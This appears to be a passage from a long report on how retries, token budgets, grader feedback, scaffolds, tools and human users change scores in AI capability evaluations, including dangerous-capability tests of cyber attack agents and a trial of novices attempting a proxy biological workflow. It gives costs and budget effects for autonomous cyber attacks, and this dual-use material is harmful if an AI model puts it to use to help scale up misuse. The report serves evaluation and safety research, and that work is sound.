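High absolute scores can be just as misleading. In another comparison that Yang and colleagues report, a system for reconstructing heard sentences from brain data scored 0.830 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. It scored nearly as high, 0.819, when given matched noise instead. Someone who saw only the first score might think the system had recovered most of the meaning from the brain data.

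Better habits did not stop the duration shortcut from spreading. Jayalath and Parker Jones list a dozen later studies and benchmarks that extended, tested or incorporated the method, including some of their own earlier work. Researchers can adopt noise controls and still miss a shortcut if those controls happen to remove it.

A component's score can understate what the whole system can do, and a system can produce fluent output and score well from its prior alone. To tell which has happened, evaluators need to test the component, the rest of the system without it, and the two together on the same task. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the rest of the system includes any hints, tools and human help, which may explain a success that looks like the model's own.

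## Repeated attempts, feedback and larger token budgets

An AI agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it act, see the result and act again. Like a decoder, it can produce many candidate answers, one of which may be right, but it can also notice that a step has failed and redo it, which a decoder cannot. Both abilities can raise a low score to a high one, and two short formulas give the size of the increase.

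### Retries and chains

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent succeeds at a task on 2% of tries, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An evaluator who ran the task only five times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no success, and might well conclude that the agent can't do it.

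The other formula is for tasks in which every step must succeed. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ. For 30 steps at 95% each, that is 21%. If the agent notices every failed step and retries it once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which has probability 0.05², or 0.25%. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.9975³⁰, or 93%.

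The result depends heavily on whether the agent notices its failures. If it notices only half of them, each step succeeds 97.4% of the time and the whole task 45% of the time. The agent also has to be able to undo a mistake, which it can't do if it has deleted the only copy of a file.

### When another try repeats the same mistake

An average success rate of 2% across 100 tasks can mean that an agent has a 2% chance at each task, or that it always completes two of them and never completes the other 98. With a hundred tries at each task, the agent would complete about 87 tasks in the first case and two in the second.

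Real models fall somewhere between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses public data on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, attempting 128 maths problems. On average, the model solved a problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. Its success rates on the individual problems imply that ten tries would solve only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, would help less than one might hope, because it mostly got stuck on the same problems.

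A model that almost never solves a problem can still solve it if a user tries enough times. Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 tries to 98.44% after 10,000. But for most of the problems solved only in the later tries, the model gave a single right answer among thousands of wrong ones, and a user has to find it.

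### When nobody can tell which try worked

Suppose a user keeps trying until a checker, such as a set of software tests, accepts an answer. Let c be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. However many tries the user makes, the chance of ending up with a right answer cannot exceed

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

If the agent with a 2% chance of success per try uses a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, its success rate can't exceed 67%, however many tries it gets. With 100 tries it reaches 64%, compared with 87% if the checker accepted no wrong answers. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the limit falls to 29%. Wrong answers are so much more common than right ones that even a fairly strict checker accepts many of them.

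In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded that a weak model with unlimited retries at writing code can't match a single try by a sufficiently strong one if the tests used to check the code are imperfect. They also found that when accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty, the best number of tries is often below ten.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. On one set of maths problems that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Choosing the most common answer from many attempts has a similar weakness. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method stayed near 43% correct while the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts reached 98%. Current models would do far better on these problems, but being newer does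 not make a model's errors independent.

### A test with larger budgets

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a large study of how much the test set-up affects agents' scores. The study used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The team tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two, both in cybersecurity, the team reused AISI's earlier results.

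They mainly changed the token budget, which is the amount of text, measured in words or parts of words, that a model may read and write during one run. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, which they describe as 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. When a run got too long for the model to take in at once, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, though a second model ended the run if the agent kept submitting the same one.

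Each model had ten runs on each task. In five of them, the scaffold reported to the agent whether each answer was right and stopped the run at the first right answer. (For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it reported a score instead.) In the other five, the scaffold reported only that it had saved the agent's answer.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual limit and the new one. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are in the benchmark's own points. Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

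| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
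| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A larger budget raised scores a lot on two benchmarks and hardly at all on three. The two large gains are uncertain because the spread around them is nearly as large as the gains. The FrontierMath set also had only 12 problems, so 12 percentage points is about one and a half problems.

The gains in software look small partly because of the token limit they are measured from. The new limits were only 1.4 times the top of the usual range for TerminalBench and 1.9 times for SWE-Bench Pro, far less than "10 to 1,000 times". In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Both results can be right, because an evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed a good deal of improvement, almost all of which appeared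 by 7 million.

The HealthBench result is harder to dismiss, because 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a different scaffold might still have produced larger gains.

### Does the feedback give the game away?

Someone who wants to misuse an agent usually has no answer key. If the agents did well only because a grader kept telling them when they were wrong, their scores overstate what such a person could get from them. Feedback can also make multiple-choice questions meaningless, because an agent that learns whether each guess is right can try every option. McFadyen and colleagues therefore left such questions out of Humanity's Last Exam.

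The runs without feedback partly address this objection. Without feedback, the gain from a larger budget was almost the same on FrontierMath and about half as large on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers also measured how much the agents gained from submitting more than one answer. The next table shows the rise, in percentage points, from the first answer to the best result over a whole run. For HealthBench, a score above a fixed level counts as correct.

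| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents had no tools, so the grader was their only outside check. This can't fully explain why feedback helped, because the agents also had no tools on HealthBench, where feedback made no clear difference.

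However, the researchers counted a run without feedback as successful if any of its answers was right, even though the agent didn't know which one. This oracle score, like the one for a decoder's candidate list, gives the runs an advantage that a real user would lack. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that found a right answer tended to keep it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

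How much the objection matters therefore depends on whether the user can tell from the task itself what worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where answers can already be checked, as when an agent can run a program, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert questions, so the gains there are poor evidence of what a user without the answers could get. AISI ran its cyber benchmarks only with feedback, but this is less of a problem because an agent trying to get into a computer system can generally tell whether it got in.

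### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget for one long run or divide it among several shorter ones. At the highest limits, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that ten short runs would solve 60.6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam at least once, compared with 41.7% for one long run. On HealthBench the figures were 78.4% and 50.1%. The advantage was only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, which require an agent to build something up over many steps. On those, ten short runs did better only when the total budget reached several million tokens, because with smaller budgets each run was too short to make much progress.

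The two large gains should be discounted somewhat, because long runs often ended before using their full token budget. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all of those on HealthBench ended because the agent was repeating itself. Ten short runs had the same total limit as one long run, but they probably used more of it.

Another problem with HealthBench is that a language model grades the answers, and its scores are noisy. In a check, two stronger models judged that about 17% of answers had scored at least 0.2 too high, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and about 18% at least 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which would be true of an average. But a best-of-ten score keeps the highest result, so errors that raise a score count far more than errors that lower it. If the errors were independent, there would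 be an 84% chance that at least one of ten answers scored at least 0.2 too high. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam passed only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the gain on that test is much more reliable.

Other work suggests that the best choice is often in between. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which every attempt gets a numerical score, such as packing shapes into a space. It compared results using Elo ratings, the system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. If one side has n independent tries and the other has m, the best of all n + m tries is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side's odds of winning are n to m. Having ten times as many tries is therefore worth exactly 400 points, whatever the task.

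Several agents initially gained faster than this, presumably because they could build on their earlier work within a run. Later all of them gained more slowly, and the tokens would have been better used on a fresh start. On one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three parallel runs beat a single long run by 264 points and ten short runs by 355, which means they would win about 82% of comparisons with the single run and 89% with the ten short runs.

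### What newer models do with more tokens

Newer models scored higher at the largest token budgets on every benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues compared except HealthBench. The gains came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and to a lesser extent from using fewer tokens for the same task.

This is the basis for AISI's warning that tests with a fixed budget will increasingly understate models' abilities as they improve, but the evidence is strong only on some tasks. Once a model had begun to succeed, extra tokens helped newer models clearly more than older ones on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the shorter cyber tasks. On the other three benchmarks compared, the model's age made little difference. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

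Newer models gained less than older ones from dividing a budget among ten short runs. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models solved fewer problems that way than in one long run. An evaluator who gives every model many short attempts may therefore think the test is generous while missing more and more of what the newest models can do.

### Token budgets in cyber tests

AISI's shorter cyber tasks are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent must find hidden text in a deliberately flawed computer system. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. There were too few runs to determine the exact rates,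 but enough to show that they were still rising.

At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10, and no run cost as much as $60. Testing is expensive because an evaluator needs to run many tasks several times each, but an attacker with one target could make 100 average runs for about $1,000.

Harder cyber tests use a simulated network. One such test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With enough tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions for the same model.

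A fixed token limit hinders agents most on long tasks. AISI found that across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent had needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and notes that the person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get them. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that evaluators could match the skill of a state, but evaluators mainly need money to match its token budget.

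AISI still keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking how the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete changes over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for the measure to work, and changing it would make old and new results hard to compare.

The token limit affects both the measured level of capability and its trend over time. AISI estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the length of task the best recent models can complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14, and makes the past year's trend about 60% steeper. The 14 hours is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

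Retries and larger token budgets have not made up for every difference between models. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated network yet, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the retry formula, repeated failures can't rule out a small chance of success per try, but a user would probably need a great many tries with GPT-5.6 Sol to match one try with either newer model.

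### Once, or every time

For most of these scores, an agent needs to succeed only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models succeed over repeated tries. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, and arranged them in groups of four close variants. They chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, the same five averaged 86%.

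If all 16 answers were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get a whole group right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. For the same reason, retries did less for them than the formula predicts, as the results for the best and worst of the 18 models show:

| | One try | Right at least once in four tries | Right in all four tries |
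|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, predicted | | over 99.9% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, measured | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, predicted | | 99.0% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, measured | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% |

The predictions assume that every try at every question has the same independent chance of success. For GPT-6.2 Astra, three more tries added a tenth of a percentage point.

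Changing the question had a different effect from repeating it. A model's failure on one question was only weak evidence that it would fail the other three in the group. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four variants in a group correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on them had been unrelated. This suggests that rewording a request may give a user something closer to a fresh try than repeating it. Kelly and colleagues didn't test this directly, since some of their variants had different answers.

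A model could look dangerous on one kind of score but not on another, and which score matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If a user can fail 99 times without consequences and recognise the one success, the relevant score is the chance of succeeding at least once. Consistency matters more if a failure alerts a defender or uses up something scarce, or if the user can't tell a good result from a bad one.

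### How far the comparison with decoders holds

An agent with a checker works like a noisy-channel decoder in that one part proposes candidates and evidence from elsewhere helps to choose between them. The formula for the checker's ceiling is Bayes' theorem, with p as the prior and the checker's acceptance as the evidence. An agent that is right 2% of the time can therefore be part of a very good system if the check is strict enough, just as a poor brain reader could.

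The comparison is weaker for errors. Zweig and Nedel could give their decoder a table of the recogniser's typical mistakes, but nobody has such a table for agents. The rates c and f change with the task and with the model whose answers the checker sees. An agent also changes its surroundings as it works, so a mistake at one step can alter all the later evidence, whereas a decoder's mistakes don't change the speaker's sentence.

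Repeated attempts help against random errors, which Shannon called noise, but not against distortion, which is the same each time. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which can very roughly be counted as distortion. The rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Correcting the distortion would require knowing in advance which questions the model always gets wrong and what errors it makes on them.

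The other difference is that an agent's prior is inside the same network as everything else. Jayalath and Parker Jones could test their language model alone or change its weight. In an agent, one network proposes a step, reads the error message and decides whether the step worked, so an evaluator has no separate weight to adjust and no clean way to measure the prior alone. The evaluator could hide the results of the agent's actions and see how well it guesses, but a model that never sees a result may behave strangely, as a brain reader does when it receives random numbers. If the agent checks its own answers, the belief that produced a mistake may also lead it to approve that mistake.

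Shannon could use a simple channel's error rates to calculate how much information would get through, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for an agent. AISI lists predicting performance at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones as an open question, and for now it runs its hardest tasks with very large budgets.

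## Tools, scaffolds and human users

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. It scored 70.3% on the benchmark's standard set-up. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The two set-ups differed in what the scaffold let the model remember between moves. Tools and human users can change a score as much as memory can, though a human user sometimes lowers it.

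### What a tool changes

A language model does long arithmetic by predicting digits, and sometimes it predicts a wrong one. With a calculator, it only has to choose the right calculation and enter it. The calculator removes one source of error and leaves the others unchanged, whereas in the brain-reading systems, the language model and the signal reader both gave uncertain evidence about the same word.

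Suppose a task requires 40 calculations, all of which must be right. The three models in this made-up example differ in how often they choose the right calculation and how often they can do it correctly themselves:

| Model | Chooses correctly | Calculates correctly | Task success alone | Task success with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 97% | 4% | 13% |
| Better | 99.5% | 97% | 24% | 82% |
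| Best | 99.5% | 99.9% | 79% | 82% |

The calculator adds about 9 percentage points for the weak model, 58 for the better one and 3 for the best. The weak model often uses it for the wrong calculation, and the best model hardly needs it. An evaluator therefore can't measure how much a tool helps one model and assume that the next model will gain the same amount.

Agents that can run code can also build their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs while playing games. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch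 pad.

### What a scaffold adds

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the software around it stores the information and supplies it again. Its context window, the amount it can take in at once, is also limited. A scaffold for a long task therefore has to select what to give the model at each step.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a scaffold that stores an agent's findings in files. The agent makes a short series of moves to test a guess about a game's rules, then writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts it may reuse. The files remain available after the context window fills up, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover the rules. For ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, several agents write and test programs separately, and then another agent inspects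 their solutions and revises the answers.

The system ran offline on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. The ARC-AGI-3 entry needed one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices, including extra training and compressing the model to fit the hardware, so the scores don't measure how much the files or the checking contributed.

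A scaffold can also let a model put off deciding what to remember. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the contest's paper track with a scaffold that records everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search the record with code. This helps when an observation that looked unimportant early in a game turns out to matter later.

### One model, two scores

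ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal itself, and its score depends partly on how many moves it uses. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of the games.

On the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other set-up, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets long, it uses "compaction", which replaces earlier material with a shorter version. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both set-ups in September 2026, at six levels of reasoning effort:

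| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gain in points | Cut in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 53% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 44% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 54% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 51% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 34% |

ARC Prize's headline figures are the best scores with the standard set-up (62.7%) and with the adapter (99.9%), but these come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the adapter always added at least 35 percentage points and cut the cost by at least a third. An evaluator who used only the standard set-up would conclude that reasoning effort greatly affects the score, even though it made almost no difference with the adapter.

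*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the secondary figures deserve less trust than the two headline scores. The article's title overstates the harness's role, because an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already used the same two memory features in July and scored far lower.

GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when its researchers retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

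A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), says that the official set-up for ARC-AGI-3 discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest messages. Fixing both problems raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth. To retain the reasoning, a programmer only had to include the previous response's ID in each request.

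OpenAI measured this improvement on the public games, which probably explains why its starting score was 13.3% rather than the official 7.8%. The Decoder notes that the improved score of 38.3% is higher than the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but that comparison is shaky if the two models played different games. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told the outlet that letting companies use different settings raises "a potential parity issue". He considered it acceptable if companies clearly report their settings and the cost.

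GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with these features and GPT-6 Astra nearly 100%, so the later result required a better model as well as a better set-up. But there is some evidence that the scaffold matters more. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands scaffold and 30.16% without it. If both scores cover the same games, a good enough scaffold can make up for almost all of the difference between models on this benchmark. The result would be less impressive if the scaffold's designers had studied the games, and a test on unseen games could rule out that explanation.

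The set-up also affects which model looks best. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% there but 97.5% with an adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they serve different purposes. The standard set-up makes comparisons fairer because every company's model gets the same simple interface. The adapter score better shows what a customer can get from a model by using its developer's features.

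The adapter score is more relevant to a test of dangerous capabilities. A user could get GPT-5.6 Sol to remember its reasoning by reading the documentation, without being an expert in building agents. An evaluator who left the feature off would have underestimated what an ordinary programmer could do with the model.

### Earlier gains without retraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed methods for improving a model after its initial training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing between answers. They measured each gain by estimating how much training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most methods, this was more than five times the original amount, and for some it was more than twenty times. Methods that required further training typically cost less than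 1% as much as the original training.

Those estimates came from published results, not new experiments, and each applied to a particular benchmark. Multiplying them is not a valid way to find the effect of using several methods at once, because a tool and a better prompt, for example, might prevent the same mistakes.

In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in software, revisited a dangerous-capability test, a cybersecurity benchmark from Meta on which language models had done badly. The team thought the models were tested without the resources that human researchers normally rely on, so its Naptime project let them inspect code, run programs and make several independent attempts. The best score on one group of tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on a more advanced group from 0.24 to 0.76. Project Zero changed the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts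 together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown flaw in the widely used database software SQLite later that year. Cyber evaluators now routinely test interactive agents, as in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. A new scaffold has to improve on those agents, so it is unlikely to repeat the twentyfold gain over a model that could not run a program.

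### When a more elaborate scaffold doesn't help

In February 2026, the independent evaluator METR published a comparison by its researcher Jurkovic that found no clear advantage for Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI, over METR's general-purpose scaffolds (METR, 2026). METR uses these scaffolds to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sceptics had suspected that the scaffolds made these estimates too low. It seemed reasonable to expect the companies' agents to do better, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put a great deal of work into them.

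The simplest of the four scaffolds is METR's ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In METR's other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, other copies propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Codex resembles ReAct but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a simple loop, but its main agent can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both commercial products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, and each company optimised its product for its own models.

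Jurkovic used bootstrap samples, which are drawn repeatedly from the results to estimate how much they depend on chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some obvious explanations didn't account for the result. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon. The scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so Jurkovic rescored those runs. A version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better, but Jurkovic doubted it would more than double the time horizon.

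The transcripts show how a scaffold can hurt an agent's performance. A to-do list may help an agent finish a long task, but it can also make the agent more likely to finish a bad plan. In one run, Opus 4.5 used Claude Code to make a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries, it repeatedly used up most of them with an automated script that did not print the results.

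The METR results are compatible with the huge gains on ARC-AGI-3. All four of METR's scaffolds let the agent work in a loop and learn from the results of its actions, whereas ARC-AGI-3's official set-up had been discarding information that GPT-5.6 Sol needed. Similarly, Madishetty gained far more by correcting one badly chosen decoder setting than Feghhi and colleagues did by replacing a decoder that was already well tuned.

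METR compared scaffolds on only two models and on autonomous tasks, mostly in software, so the comparison can't establish that scaffolds no longer matter. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 worked better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Testing every model with one fixed scaffold could therefore underestimate what some of them can do, even if that scaffold works well on average.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

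Developers can train a model to do work that once required a scaffold. Many of the prompting methods in the 2023 survey got models to reason in steps, which current reasoning models do without special instructions. The old prompts then add little, just as the calculator added little for the best model in the arithmetic example.

A better model may also be able to use a feature that barely helped its predecessor. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 25 percentage points. On ARC Prize's own tests, the adapter raised the best score by 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These gains rise and then fall, as in the arithmetic example, but they are weak evidence for a general trend. The games differed, and scores could not exceed 100%, so easy games may be hiding some of the adapter's contribution to the Astra models. Gemini 4 Argon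 still gained 48 points.

The safest conclusion is that the benefit of a particular scaffold often shrinks over time, while new models add features that a test can leave out. For example, a test can omit private reasoning that persists between actions only if the model has such reasoning. Evaluators therefore need to check the current model's features instead of applying an old estimate of scaffold gains.

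Developers can help evaluators choose a set-up because they know which ones they trained a model to use. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex. Such help makes evaluators more dependent on the company whose model they are testing, but GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score shows how much capability a test can miss without it.

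### The user as part of the system

Claude Code and Codex usually have a human user who checks their work and redirects them. METR's autonomous tests had no user, so when GPT-5 with Codex ended a run by offering further help, as it often did, no one was there to respond. A user might have accepted the offer or noticed that the work was wrong, so testing without a user can lower a system's score.

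How much a person adds depends on what they know. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants, and considers it highly useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence. This impression comes from using the model and reading other users' reactions, not from a controlled comparison. A 2025 trial by the biosecurity research organisation Active Site gives much better evidence about novices.

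Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either language models or the internet alone. They worked independently for eight weeks on hands-on tasks that stood in for a dangerous biological workflow. Active Site reported that four of the 77 people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

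Such small numbers can't rule out a substantial benefit. If ten people in the language-model group had finished, its completion rate would have been about twice the internet group's, but the difference still would not have been statistically significant. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that these models did not make novices reliably successful, but weaker evidence that they made no difference.

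In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked more closely at where the novices had failed. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focuses on one task. Before starting its practical part, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Language models should have been particularly useful for this.

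In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested any materials seemed to have requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. Poor practical skill therefore looked like the main obstacle. But many participants had requested several options, and the analysis counted a request as correct if it included the right materials. The figure of 56 was in effect an oracle score, since it doesn't show how many participants knew which option was right.

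Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks to find out what each person had actually used in the last attempt:

| Stage | People remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the language-model group | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

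Of the people who had chosen correctly, about 21% completed the task on the original count and 41% on the revised count. Practical skill was still a serious obstacle, but mistakes in the computer-based part had stopped many people before that skill could decide the outcome.

The transcripts showed that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore argue that tacit knowledge, which people acquire through hands-on practice, was not the only barrier. They do not assume that everyone with the wrong materials would have succeeded with the right ones. As a rough illustration, if all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had completed the task, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. Even with 25 successes, two-thirds of the original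 group would have failed.

### Why good answers did not become success

Earlier results had given reason to expect more from the combination. In one study cited by CSIS, for example, a frontier model helped non-experts write feasible laboratory protocols. But a wrong choice or practical mistake after the protocol is written can still ruin the work. Written advice can't correct a mistake at the bench unless the user notices the problem and describes it to the model.

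Novices are also bad at checking a model's answers, so asking it again helps them little. An agent writing software can run a test in seconds, while a laboratory worker may wait much longer for a result and, if the experiment fails, may not know which step caused the failure.

A person's questions also limit what a model can contribute. The 2025 models did much worse with low-quality prompts than the 2026 models did. A benchmark normally supplies the facts needed to answer a question, but a novice may leave out an important detail without realising that it matters, giving the model an incomplete or distorted account of the problem. A stronger model may infer what the person meant or ask for the missing detail. A test with carefully written questions would hardly measure this ability.

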